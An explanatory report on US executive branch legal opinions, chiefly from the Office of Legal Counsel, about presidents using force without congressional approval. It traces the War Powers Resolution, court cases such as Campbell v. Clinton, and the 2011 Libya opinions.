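# US executive branch legal opinions on using force without congressional approval

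## Who decides on war in the United States, and why executive lawyers matter

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund the armed forces, and makes the president their commander. It leaves open how large an attack a president may order abroad before Congress has voted. Since the 1990s, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) have largely answered that question in practice, advising presidents that they may order limited attacks on their own authority. Presidents of both parties have acted on that advice, or on related readings of statutes by other government lawyers, in Libya in 2011, against the Islamic State from 2014, in Syria in 2018, against boats and then in Venezuela in 2025 and 2026, and in Iran in 2025 and 2026. The same reasoning would be relevant if a president wanted to destroy an AI facility in another country.

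### The constitutional text and two ways of reading it

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power "To declare War" (the Declare War Clause), along with powers to raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both. Article II vests the executive power in the president and makes him Commander in Chief. "Article II authority" is the power presidents claim under those Article II provisions to use force without a statute. Both sides of the debate accept that a president may fight back when someone attacks the United States, but they disagree about attacks that the United States begins.

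On one reading of the Constitution, Congress must approve any attack that is not a response to one. Mitch Ruhl's *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (2026) bases this reading on the Constitutional Convention of 1787. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war. Pierce Butler of South Carolina wanted to give that power to the president, but no one supported him. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts was astonished to hear, in a republic, "a motion to empower the Executive alone to declare war". James Madison then persuaded the delegates to replace "make" with "declare", so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. On this account, the new wording made an exception for defense and left the rest of the power to make war with Congress.

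The first presidents mostly talked that way too. George Washington went to Congress before taking the offensive against the Northwest Confederacy, an alliance of Native American nations. In 1801, when Tripoli was already at war with the United States, Thomas Jefferson told Congress that he could not "go beyond the line of defense" without its sanction. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that a navy captain acted unlawfully when he seized a ship on the president's orders, because the orders went further than the statute Congress had passed.

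The early record is more mixed than Jefferson's message suggests. Ruhl notes, following the legal scholar Michael Ramsey, that Jefferson's orders to his naval commander allowed offensive action if war broke out. Alexander Hamilton argued that once a foreign nation makes war on the United States, Congress does not need to declare it. But both points concern wars started by a foreign power, so they give little support to a president who wants to strike first.

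The rival reading relies on what presidents have done since the founding. Jack Goldsmith (2025), in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, grants that the framers would not have thought a president could send stealth bombers against Iran's nuclear sites on his own authority. Goldsmith, a law professor who once served in OLC, thinks this settles little because so much has changed since then. Congress built larger and larger standing forces, gave them more powerful weapons and rarely restricted their use. Presidents then used them without authorization "scores and scores of times", including in Korea in 1950, Panama in 1989 and Kosovo in 1999. In an NPR report carried by KIOS, *Why Congress rarely pushes back when presidents deploy military force* (2026), the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman explained that the early republic had hardly any standing force, so a president who wanted to fight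 abroad first had to ask Congress for the money.

Lawyers call this kind of argument historical gloss. When one branch acts in a certain way for long enough and the other goes along, the practice counts as evidence of what the Constitution means. Goldsmith cites the legal scholar Curtis Bradley, who concludes that practice supports the president's claim of authority to conduct "limited military engagements", meaning ones that the president does not expect to last long or to need substantial ground troops. In a broader version of the argument, which Goldsmith calls plausible, the framers' main check on the president was Congress's control of money and the standing military. On that view, a president would break no rule by using forces that Congress had supplied without conditions.

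The gloss argument depends on the claim that Congress went along. Members complained about many of these operations, and Congress's failure to pass a law forbidding one is poor evidence of consent, because the president could have vetoed it. Goldsmith himself doubts that Congress's acquiescence has constitutional weight beyond a few basic categories, such as defending the country from armed attack and defending citizens abroad. He concludes that no settled rule exists.

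Both sides can quote the Supreme Court's decision in the *Prize Cases* (1863). The Court upheld, by five votes to four, the blockade of Confederate ports that Abraham Lincoln had ordered while Congress was out of session. The majority wrote that a president facing invasion must "resist force by force", but also that he "has no power to initiate or declare a war". Defenders of presidential power respond to the second statement by arguing that a short bombing campaign is not a "war" in the constitutional sense. OLC uses this argument in the second part of its two-part test, which is whether the planned fighting is large enough to be a war in that sense.

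### The War Powers Resolution, step by step

Congress tried to recover its role by statute. In 1950 Harry Truman had sent troops to Korea without its approval, and the war lasted three years. Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, which began in 1969, led to congressional hearings. In November 1973 Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* over Nixon's veto, and it has never amended the text.

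Section 2(c) comes close to writing the Congress-first reading into law. It lists three situations in which a president may send forces into hostilities: Congress has declared war, Congress has passed a "specific statutory authorization", or someone has caused a national emergency by attacking US territory or US troops. If the list were binding, a president could not order a first strike on his own authority. But it appears under the heading "Purpose and policy" and describes how presidents exercise their powers without ordering them to do anything. Under section 8(d), nothing in the resolution is meant to alter the constitutional authority of either branch. A president who believes that Article II gives him broader power can therefore treat section 2(c) as Congress's opinion. The list also omits the defense of citizens abroad, which is one of the few presidential powers that Goldsmith thinks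 practice may have settled.

The president's duties under the War Powers Resolution begin in section 3. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent, and must keep consulting until the forces are out of that situation.

Next comes the report. Section 4 gives the president 48 hours to write to the leaders of both chambers after any of three events:

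- forces enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
- forces equipped for combat enter another country's territory, airspace or waters, with exceptions for supply, repair and training;
- new arrivals substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

In the report, the president must explain why he acted, cite his constitutional and legislative authority, and estimate the scope and duration of the involvement. He must report again at least every six months while the involvement lasts.

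Only the first of those events starts the 60-day clock in section 5(b). The president must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress has declared war, has specifically authorized the operation, has extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the country. The 60 days run from the day the president files the report or the day it is due, whichever is earlier. In theory, then, he cannot delay the deadline by failing to report, and it falls no later than 62 days after the fighting begins. He can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. All of this depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the statute does not define, and the Obama administration used that gap in Libya.

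The War Powers Resolution's 60-day period does not authorize the president to use force, though people often read it that way. Under section 8(d), the resolution gives the president no authority that he would not have had without it, so even on day three he needs a legal basis in a statute or Article II. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, told NPR that it is wrong to read the resolution as "a blank check for 60 days". Goldsmith complains that, in effect, the resolution does not constrain a president during those first 60 days. This is compatible with Hathaway's point, because the resolution does not require a president to stop until the period ends.

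Section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution also bars anyone from inferring permission to fight from a spending bill or a treaty unless Congress has specifically authorized the fighting and stated that it means to satisfy the resolution. In 1971 the federal appeals court in New York had held that military appropriations were enough to authorize the war in Southeast Asia.

Under this design, the operation has to end if Congress does nothing, so the president has no bill to veto. Section 5(c) also lets Congress order forces out sooner, at any time, by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers and never goes to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot override executive action in that way; it has to pass a measure that the president can sign or veto. Many scholars think that *Chadha* invalidated section 5(c). Others disagree, and no court has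 ruled on the question. Congress has passed a resolution under section 5(c) only twice, about Somalia in 1993 and about Iran in June 2026.

After *Chadha*, Congress added a fast-track procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. The full Senate first passed one under that procedure in December 2018, on US involvement in Yemen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). A president will presumably veto any order to stop his own war, so a binding order needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The 1973 statute required the president to get approval from Congress to continue a war past the deadline, but if he continues without it, Congress has to act to stop him. The statute sets no penalty and gives no one a right to sue.

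### The Office of Legal Counsel

A president needs legal advice on what these texts permit before he gives an order, and OLC usually provides it on the constitutional question. Its work goes back to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which required the attorney general to advise the president and the heads of departments on questions of law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice page *Office of Legal Counsel*. The attorney general has delegated that task to the office. An assistant attorney general, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, runs it with help from deputies and career attorneys, according to a budget document by the Office of Legal Counsel (2024). Requests come from the Counsel to the President, the White House's lawyer, as well as from departments, agencies and other parts of the Justice Department. Congress and the courts cannot request advice because the office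 may advise only the executive branch, as it wrote in *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005).

The statutes that the department cites use the words "advice" and "opinions". The opinions are binding because of how the executive branch has organized itself. OLC uses the attorney general's delegated authority, and an executive order sends legal disputes between agencies to the attorney general for resolution. In its current working rules, *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), the office calls its advice to officials "controlling". The same rules show a limit to that control. Before OLC writes an opinion for an agency whose head the president cannot fire at will, it asks for a written promise that the agency will follow the answer.

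The 2010 rules, signed by David Barron, then the acting head, require OLC's lawyers to give their best understanding of the law, not an advocate's defense of what the administration wants. The rules also include "facilitating the work of the Executive Branch" in the office's job, so a lawyer who finds a plan unlawful should look for a lawful alternative. On the division of power between the branches, OLC treats precedent and historical practice as especially relevant, and it ordinarily gives "great weight" to its own past opinions. In war powers, this material accumulates in favor of presidents acting alone, because later opinions can cite attacks that went ahead without Congress, while an attack that a president called off on legal advice may leave no public trace.

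A formal opinion is a signed memorandum. OLC drafts it after the requesting agency provides its own analysis, then has a second deputy review it and checks every citation. Much of OLC's advice never takes that form. According to the 2010 rules, the office "frequently" advises orally or by e-mail, sometimes under severe time pressure. Under the same rules, lawyers should avoid judging past conduct, except in opinions that "confirm or memorialize past advice". So a president can order an attack relying on oral advice, and the full written argument can follow later.

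The office decides separately whether to publish an opinion. It presumes that it should publish significant opinions promptly, but it withholds them when they would reveal classified information, interfere with law enforcement, or expose internal deliberations and confidential legal advice. Military operations routinely involve classified information, so the public may not see the legal argument until long after an attack, if at all.

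### Why the courts rarely get to answer

In its 2010 rules, OLC says it often handles new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, where its advice "may effectively be the final word". War powers is a clear example. According to Ruhl, judges since 1973 have dismissed nearly every war powers suit brought by members of Congress, soldiers and private citizens.

When courts decline to rule on whether a president may use force, they rely mostly on two doctrines. Standing requires a plaintiff to show a personal injury that was caused by the act he challenges and that a court order would probably remedy. The political question doctrine bars courts from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president, or for which courts have no workable legal standard.

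*Dellums v. Bush* came closest to a ruling for Congress. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, George H. W. Bush sent about 230,000 troops to the Persian Gulf, and in November he announced a further buildup to have "an adequate offensive military option". Fifty-three House members and one senator asked a federal court in Washington to stop him from attacking Iraq without Congress's approval. Judge Harold Greene (1990) rejected the political question defense. He wrote that if the executive could decide for itself that an operation, however vast, was something other than war, Congress's power would be "at the mercy of a semantic decision". He concluded that an invasion by several hundred thousand soldiers was clearly war. He also found that the members had standing, because they stood to lose their vote on whether to go to war.

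He still refused the injunction because the dispute was not yet ripe. Only about a tenth of Congress had sued, no majority had taken a position, and Bush had not clearly committed himself to an attack. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that another judge, Royce Lamberth, dismissed an Army reservist's suit on the same day because the issues were political. Greene's opinion would be less useful for challenging a few nights of air strikes, because he expected courts to defer to the political branches when it was a close call whether the fighting amounted to war.

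Bill Clinton opened the US part of a NATO air campaign against Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, and sent Congress a report two days later. On April 28 the House voted down a declaration of war by 427 to 2, split 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes, and refused to order a withdrawal. Congress nevertheless funded the operation, and the bombing lasted 79 days, past the 60-day limit. Thirty-one House members sued. On appeal, the government's lawyers argued only that the court should not hear the case, and did not argue that the campaign was lawful.

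The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed with them in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000). It held that the members of Congress lacked standing because Congress itself could have forbidden the campaign, cut off the money or impeached the president. The court relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court had denied standing to legislators who could still try to repeal the law they were challenging.

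Judge Silberman, who wrote the court's opinion, went further in a separate opinion. He thought nobody could bring such a case, because neither "hostilities" nor "war" had a definition that judges could apply. The plaintiffs had offered several definitions, including one that an assistant attorney general had given four senators in 1994 about a planned intervention in Haiti, but he found no coherent test in any of them. Judge Tatel disagreed and thought it obvious that the country had fought a war.

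The reasoning on standing has a weakness. Judge Randolph, who also voted to dismiss, compared it to telling someone that he did not lose yesterday's battle because he can fight again tomorrow. Ruhl adds that because the president can veto a law forbidding his war, the court in effect requires a two-thirds majority to stop a war that no majority approved. Congress could refuse to fund the war with fewer votes, because spending bills need a majority to pass. But Greene had already concluded that, with troops in the field, a funding cutoff was unavailable to his plaintiffs "either politically or practically".

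*Campbell* made the next case easy to dismiss. In June 2011 ten House members from both parties, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued Barack Obama over the air campaign in Libya, with claims under both the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution. Judge Reggie Walton dismissed *Kucinich v. Obama* in October. *Obama Cleared for U.S. Troops in Libya Conflict*, from Courthouse News, reports that the members could sue neither as legislators nor as taxpayers, and that Walton again pointed to the legislative means available to them. The blog post *Judge Walton Dismisses Kucinich v. Obama* quotes his complaint about having to spend time on "the relitigation of settled questions of law".

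The plaintiffs in *Campbell* had warned that if members of Congress could not sue, soldiers might be the only people left who could. In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), Nathan Smith, an Army captain and intelligence officer, asked a court to declare whether the campaign against the Islamic State was legal, since Congress had passed no statute specifically about it. He had served at the campaign's Kuwait headquarters and supported it, calling it a "good war". Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed the suit in November 2016 on two independent grounds. She held that Smith lacked standing, because his injury was one that everybody suffers when the government breaks the law, and that the case raised political questions. *Judge Kollar-Kotelly dismisses Captain Smith's suit*, published by Just Security, agreed with only one of these grounds and stressed that she had not decided whether the campaign was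 lawful. Smith appealed, and in 2018 the D.C. Circuit vacated her order and dismissed the appeal, so his case left no decision in force on whether a soldier under orders can sue.

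## Libya, March 2011: the two-part test for acting without Congress

US forces began bombing Libya on March 19, 2011. Libya had not attacked the United States, and Congress had not voted on the campaign. Thirteen days later, Caroline Krass, principal deputy at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), signed *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), a memorandum explaining why Barack Obama had not needed a vote. It records advice that the office had given before the first strike. In it, Krass organized reasoning from various earlier opinions into two questions, which make up the two-part test.

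Protests against Muammar Qadhafi, who had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969, began in mid-February. His government responded with shelling and air attacks, some on civilians. By early March he had lost much of the east, including Benghazi. On February 26 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which called for an arms embargo and an asset freeze but did not authorize force. By March 17 Qadhafi's troops were preparing to retake Benghazi, and he promised on the radio to show "no mercy and no pity" to anyone who kept resisting.

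The Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 the same day, by ten votes to none with five abstentions. It imposed a no-fly zone and allowed, but did not require, member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of a foreign occupation force. On March 18, Obama met congressional leaders and publicly demanded that Qadhafi stop his advance. The first strikes, on March 19, targeted air defenses and military airfields. Obama reported to Congress on March 21, within the 48 hours that the War Powers Resolution allows, and he cited only his constitutional powers. By March 31 the United States had handed responsibility for the operation to NATO.

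Obama had once taken a narrower view of those powers. As a senator in 2007, he told the Boston Globe that a president could not order an attack on his own unless it was to stop an actual or imminent threat to the nation. Michael Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University, recalled the statement in *The Cost of "Empty Words"* (2011), the most detailed early critique of Krass's opinion.

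### Part one: important national interests

Krass first asked whether the operation would serve national interests important enough to support the president's Article II authority. She considered whether the president "could reasonably determine" that force served the national interest, rather than weighing those interests herself. Most of her evidence came from his own speeches and his report to Congress. One speech dates from March 28, nine days after the bombing began, so the memorandum cannot be an exact copy of the advice he acted on.

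Caroline Krass's opinion for the Justice Department identified two national interests, stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the UN Security Council. A massacre in Benghazi would have driven thousands more refugees into Egypt and Tunisia, where political transitions had just begun, and might have convinced other rulers in the region that violence against protesters works. Qadhafi had also ignored the Security Council's demand for a ceasefire, and Obama said that the Council's orders would have looked like "little more than empty words" if nobody enforced them. The United States had voted for Resolution 1973, so on this argument a president's diplomats can help create the commitment that he later cites as a reason to fight.

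Krass relied on these two interests together. She wrote that the second reinforced the first, but did not say whether either alone would have been enough for Libya.

Krass wrote in a footnote that repelling an attack is "by no means the only basis" on which a president may use force alone, so the lack of a self-defense claim did not rule out acting without Congress. In another footnote, she gave no weight to any interest in removing Qadhafi, because Obama wanted him gone but had said he would pursue this by non-military means. Leaving regime change out of the military mission also helped her with the second question, because in 1995 OLC had cited the lack of any plan to change a political regime as one reason why a mission to Bosnia was not a war.

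### Part two: war in the constitutional sense

On the second question, Krass conceded only "one possible constitutionally based limit" on the president's power. She wrote that a planned operation that amounts to war in the constitutional sense "may require" prior approval from Congress. By writing "possible" and "may", she avoided committing OLC to the view that Congress must approve even a large war.

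An operation will generally meet the threshold only if it involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically with US personnel at significant risk over a substantial period. No single factor decides the outcome. The lawyers apply this standard to the operation's "anticipated nature, scope, and duration", so they judge the president's plan before anyone knows how the fighting will go.

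Krass took most of her factors from two Office of Legal Counsel documents signed by Walter Dellinger, who headed the office under Bill Clinton: *Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Haiti* (1994) and *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995). The three operations compare as follows.

| Factor | Haiti, 1994 | Bosnia, 1995 | Libya, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
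| Ground troops | Up to 20,000 | About 20,000 | None, except possibly for search and rescue |
| Withdrawal | President reported an exit strategy to Congress | Harder than for air forces; NATO would leave if the peace collapsed | Easier, with no troops on the ground |
| Bombardment | None planned before the landing | Earlier NATO air strikes, then a peace agreement | Air strikes, but not to prepare a ground invasion |
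| Expected casualties | Low on both sides | Some risk, but sustained fighting unlikely | Low for US forces |
| Aim | Restore the elected government | Enforce a peace agreement | Protect civilians without taking territory |
| Consent | Elected government requested the troops | Warring parties invited the troops | None from the Libyan government, whose forces were the target |

Libya was an easier case than the other two on ground troops and withdrawal. Dellinger's Bosnia opinion had called putting 20,000 soldiers on the ground an "essentially different, and more problematic" kind of intervention than air or naval operations. Soldiers can be hard to withdraw from a fight, so Congress's power to declare war may be "effectively foreclosed" by the time it votes. Congress can end an air campaign with less danger to the people carrying it out.

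The other factors are less favorable. Dellinger had said that the consensual nature of the Bosnian mission deserved "considerable weight", and his Haiti letter also relied centrally on the request from Haiti's elected government. Krass described both operations without mentioning the invitations, and she did not weigh consent for Libya, where the United States was attacking the government's own forces.

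Krass also changed how the test treats bombing. In the Haiti letter, Dellinger had counted the absence of "extreme use of force, as for example preparatory bombardment" in the president's favor. The Libya operation consisted of bombardment, but Krass answered that it was not preparing the way for a ground invasion, which makes the factor much narrower. Dellinger had also asked whether US forces would "suffer or inflict" substantial casualties. Krass quoted those words when she described Haiti, but for Libya she mentioned only the low risk to US forces. If losses on the other side do not count, a heavy attack from a safe distance will rarely qualify as a war under the test.

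Krass's better precedents were air campaigns. NATO bombed Bosnia for 17 days in 1995 and Yugoslavia for about two months in 1999, both without specific prior approval from Congress, and the Yugoslav campaign was more intensive than anything Obama said he planned. But that campaign, which was at issue in *Campbell v. Clinton*, is a contested precedent. Krass wrote that Congress later ratified it, citing an OLC opinion from 2000. Congress had only funded it, however, and under section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution, funding does not ordinarily count as authorization.

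### Where the test came from

The first question goes back to a 1941 opinion by Attorney General Robert Jackson about training British flying students in the United States. Jackson wrote that presidents could send forces abroad on missions of goodwill or rescue, or to protect "American lives or property or American interests". OLC's lawyers have quoted that sentence ever since, usually for the phrase "American interests". Jackson was describing sending forces abroad, which does not have to involve an attack.

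The argument about the United Nations came from the Korean War. In 1950 the State Department defended Harry Truman's intervention by calling the UN's survival as an effective organization "a paramount United States interest". According to a 1951 government memorandum, a Security Council resolution could also "furnish a new ground" for a president's decision to use troops.

The Justice Department's *Authority to Use United States Military Forces in Somalia* (1992) combined these two strands. George H. W. Bush wanted to send troops to protect famine relief from armed bands who were stealing the supplies. Timothy Flanigan, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), wrote that past opinions allowed a president to commit troops "for the purpose of protecting important national interests", wording Krass later used. Flanigan placed the protection of American citizens and property at the core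 of the power, and Americans were already working in Somalia. He also cited the Security Council's credibility as an interest. OLC's *Deployment of United States Armed Forces to Haiti* (2004), signed by Jack Goldsmith, then head of the office, combined the same strands. Haiti's president had fled during a rebellion, and his successor had asked for foreign help. Goldsmith relied on the thousands of Americans living there, on regional stability and on the UN's involvement.

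There were Americans to protect in Somalia and in Haiti in 2004, and local authorities had invited the troops into Haiti and Bosnia. Krass's justification for Libya included neither the protection of Americans nor an invitation.

The second question was a response to the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *The President and the War Power* (1970), William Rehnquist, later chief justice, defended Richard Nixon's attack on North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia as a tactical decision within a war that Congress had approved in the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964. But he wrote that presidents must go to Congress for hostilities "which reach a certain scale". He said Vietnam had become so large that fighting it without Congress's approval would have raised "the most serious sort of constitutional question". He called Korea, where 250,000 US troops eventually fought, the "high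 water mark" of presidents acting without express approval.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980), written during the Iran hostage crisis, concluded that the president could act without Congress to send forces to the Gulf region at some risk of fighting, rescue the hostages or retaliate if Iran harmed them, and repel an assault on vital US interests nearby. Its conclusion on Korea was more limited. A president could send forces to help an ally repel an invasion, but could not sustain the effort over time without Congress.

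Neither document contains the formula "nature, scope, and duration". Dellinger supplied it in 1994, in the Haiti letter to four senators that Judge Silberman later found too vague to apply in *Campbell*. The letter claimed less than later lawyers took from it. Dellinger rested his conclusion on a combination of three things:

- Congress had passed a nonbinding provision saying that the president did not need prior approval for Haiti if he first made certain findings, which he did;
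- the deployment complied with the War Powers Resolution;
- it was not a war in the constitutional sense.

Taylor pointed out at the time, in *The Haiti Precedent*, that Dellinger did not rely on the invasions of Grenada and Panama, which rested on a broader claim of presidential power. A year later, in the Bosnia opinion, Dellinger mentioned Panama and called Korea the "boldest claim" of authority to wage war without Congress, but said he did not need to consider claims that broad. Krass listed Panama as a precedent and used the third part of Dellinger's Haiti argument as a general test.

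### The wider claim of September 2001

Between its opinions on Haiti and Libya, the Office of Legal Counsel made a far larger claim about the president's power. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, John Yoo, a deputy in the office, wrote *The President's Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists* (2001). He concluded that the president could attack terrorist groups and the states that supported them, whether or not they had any connection to September 11. He wrote that Congress's power to declare war "does not constrain" the president's "independent and plenary" authority over military force.

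Supporters of Congress cite the change from "make" to "declare", but Yoo inferred from the same change that declaring war is a much narrower power than making it. In his account, a declaration changed two countries' legal relationship from peace to war, and countries in the eighteenth century usually fought without one. Congress could still refuse to pay for a war. The ACLU's *Index of Bush-Era OLC Memoranda Relating to Interrogation, Detention, Rendition and/or Surveillance* (2009) quotes Yoo's statement that the president's decisions on force are "for him alone and are unreviewable". A 2002 opinion, *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*, also found constitutional authority to use force against Iraq.

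Under Yoo's theory, the second question in Krass's test would be unnecessary, because no operation would be large enough for the Declare War Clause to require a congressional vote. Krass did not cite Yoo. The two approaches lead to the same result for a bombing campaign of a few weeks and differ only for a conflict closer in scale to the Korean War.

### Whether practice can settle the question

Krass's argument relies heavily on the practice of past presidents, which she called "an important indication of constitutional meaning". She had reason to rely on it, because OLC had conceded in its 1980 opinion that early in the country's history someone "perhaps could have" argued successfully that the framers meant presidents only to direct wars that Congress had declared. OLC added that the limits on presidential power at any given time are "a function of historical practice" and of the political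 relationship between the branches.

Glennon accepts that practice can shape the Constitution, but only if both branches treat the practice as a legal norm, the other branch at least acquiesces, and the precedents resemble the case at hand. He argues that OLC's precedents meet none of these conditions. Congress objected to many of the operations and had in fact authorized others, such as the wars against the Barbary states. Most of the rest involved pirates, cattle rustlers or minor naval engagements.

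The point about size is strong against the totals that OLC likes to cite. The Bosnia opinion's count of at least 125 unauthorized uses of force came from a State Department lawyer defending the Vietnam War in 1966. The opinion also quotes the Supreme Court's remark, from a case about a drug search in Mexico, that the country had used its forces abroad more than 200 times. The point is weaker against Krass's list of recent operations, which includes Panama and Yugoslavia. But that list begins in 1986, so it covers only one generation's practice, and most of the events in the two centuries she invokes were much smaller.

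Acquiescence is harder to judge, as Bosnia shows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia Implementation Force (IFOR) and Stabilization Force (SFOR)*, the House narrowly defeated a bill that would have barred funds for the troops, and the Senate passed a resolution supporting the troops and setting conditions. Neither chamber endorsed the policy. A defender of the president can say that the House had a chance to stop him and chose not to, while a critic can say that members did not want to cut off soldiers already on their way. Rehnquist's 1970 memorandum supports the critic, since he wrote that if Congress had no opportunity "to effectively object", executive conduct cannot set a precedent as a court ruling would.

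OLC's best reply is that Congress can legislate limits in advance and sometimes has. Rehnquist noted that Congress had barred sending US forces to Laos or Thailand in connection with the Vietnam War, and that the executive accepted the restriction. Krass claimed the power to act alone "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it". If Congress can write such limits and seldom does, its silence is some evidence of what it tolerates. But that evidence is weaker than OLC needs, because the president can veto the limits. This kind of practice is better evidence that presidents can get away with short campaigns than that they have a right to start them.

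### Whether the War Powers Resolution assumes the power

Krass found further support in the War Powers Resolution. Quoting Dellinger, she argued that a law with deadlines for reporting and withdrawal "makes sense only if" a president may start hostilities without prior approval. She also thought the 60-day period showed that Congress mainly wanted a say over long wars such as Korea and Vietnam. She did not claim that the statute itself authorized the bombing.

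The first inference is too strong. Even on the narrowest view of presidential power, a president may respond to an attack before Congress votes, and Congress would want a prompt report and a deadline then too. The reporting and deadline rules therefore make sense even if the president has no power to strike first. Glennon adds that the text would be the same if Congress had taken no position on when a president may start using force. He argues that, under section 8(d)(2), anyone assessing the president's power should proceed as if the War Powers Resolution did not exist.

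The drafting history fits his account. The Senate had passed a binding list of permitted uses of force: repelling an attack, retaliating for one, or forestalling one that was imminent. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the list. A footnote in the 1980 opinion cites a scholar's explanation that the chambers could not agree on the president's powers under Article II and settled for procedural rules. That suggests Congress was divided over the president's power, not that it recognized a broad one.

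OLC replies that nobody can use the statute against the president either. Libya fits none of the three situations in section 2(c), but according to the conference report, the later sections do not depend on that policy statement. OLC has held this position since a 1980 opinion that *The Unhappy Legal History of the War Powers Resolution* describes as part of the office's "surgery" on the statute. Glennon thinks Krass was inconsistent because she dismissed section 2(c) as policy while citing a nonbinding Senate resolution that had urged the Security Council to consider a no-fly zone. But she cited that resolution as background, not as a source of authority. On a fair reading, the War Powers Resolution leaves the constitutional question about where it was before 1973.

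### The Security Council as an American interest

Glennon's most original objection is that Krass let the president draw authority indirectly from a Security Council resolution. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a president enforce on his own a treaty that was not "self-executing", meaning one that has no domestic legal force until Congress passes a law to carry it out. Glennon reads the decision as placing the UN Charter in that category, so a president cannot justify an attack by saying that he is executing a Council resolution. But Krass counted the Council's credibility as an American interest, and in Glennon's view this allows a Council vote to increase the president's power under US law.

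Glennon supports this with the history of the League of Nations, whose covenant committed members to defend one another against aggression. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge wanted a reservation saying that only Congress could commit US forces. Woodrow Wilson's supporters refused to accept it, and the Senate rejected the treaty. The American officials who planned the UN remembered this, and the Charter left the supply of troops to separate agreements that each country would approve through its own constitutional processes. He concludes that the Charter moved no war power from Congress to the president. Section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution, which covers treaties as well as spending bills, supports this conclusion.

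In OLC's 1992 Somalia opinion, Flanigan wrote that a Security Council resolution imposes no legal duty on the president and is only a factor he may consider when deciding what the national interest requires. Krass repeated that the president does not need a resolution at all. On this view, his power comes from Article II, and a resolution is only a fact to consider, like an ally's request for help. Rehnquist had accepted in 1970 that the UN Charter could not replace a declaration of war where the Constitution required one. Krass's test is consistent with this because it considers the Security Council only in its first part.

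Glennon anticipated part of the reply, arguing that the House of Representatives loses its say whether a resolution orders a country to fight or merely permits it. But this assumes that the president would have lacked the power without the resolution, which OLC denies. OLC's answer therefore meets the objection about the Charter, but it also shows how easy the first part of the test is to meet. If an interest in the reputation of an international body is enough, and the president needs only a reasonable belief that it is at stake, few foreign crises would fail. Later operations did not need the UN. *Presidential War Powers as an Interactive Dynamic* (2019) notes that Obama began fighting the Islamic State in 2014 without any action by the Security Council, and in 2018 OLC found other interests to support strikes on Syria.

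### How much the word "limited" excludes

The second question therefore has to provide most of the test's restraint, and Glennon calls its standard elastic. He writes that every war has some limit; even in the Second World War the United States chose not to use chemical weapons. The first round of strikes on Libya included 160 Tomahawk missiles. He also quotes Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser in 2011. As a professor in 1994, Koh had rejected OLC's view that the president alone could decide whether an operation was large enough to be a war.

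No one applying Krass's factors could call the Second World War limited, so the comparison with it is overstated. Under the factors, a president would also need Congress's approval for a repeat of Korea or Vietnam, and probably for the invasion by several hundred thousand soldiers that Judge Greene considered in *Dellums v. Bush*. The factors give little guidance for the cases in between, and Krass set no number of days, sorties or deaths at which an air campaign becomes a war.

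Glennon has a better point about risk. Krass described what the United States would gain by acting but said little about how Libya might retaliate. The United States bombed Libya in 1986, and in 1988 Libyan agents blew up Pan Am flight 103, reportedly in retaliation, killing 270 people, including 189 Americans. A test based on the expected duration of US strikes and the danger to US forces can miss such harm to civilians, which would come months or years later.

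Glennon also argues that Congress had time to vote. He says the Security Council debated Libya for five weeks, but that figure is too high, since only 19 days separated Resolutions 1970 and 1973. Defenders of the president can answer that the real emergency was the advance on Benghazi, which left a day or less. But Congress can approve force before it knows whether a president will need it. Rehnquist's memorandum gives two examples, a 1957 law passed before Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to Lebanon and a 1962 law on Cuba. The Senate had already discussed a no-fly zone by March 1, so Obama could have asked for a conditional authorization while the diplomacy continued.

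Krass also gave no rule for an operation that goes beyond its original plan. She judged the Libyan campaign by its intended duration, but it was still under way when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired in May. The administration then had to argue about the meaning of "hostilities".

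## Libya, June 2011: a bombing campaign said not to be "hostilities"

The 60-day deadline for the Libya campaign under section 5(b) of the War Powers Resolution passed on May 20, 2011. Congress had not authorized the campaign, and American drones were still firing missiles at Libyan targets. Obama had to end the operation unless he could explain why the deadline did not apply. On June 15 his administration told Congress that it did not apply because US forces in Libya were not in "hostilities".

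Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest public version of the argument in *Libya and War Powers* (2011), his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28. He did not claim that the 60-day deadline was unconstitutional, so his case depended on the meaning of "hostilities". In written answers a few weeks later, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), he confirmed that the executive branch still held OLC's 1980 view that Congress may impose a 60-day limit.

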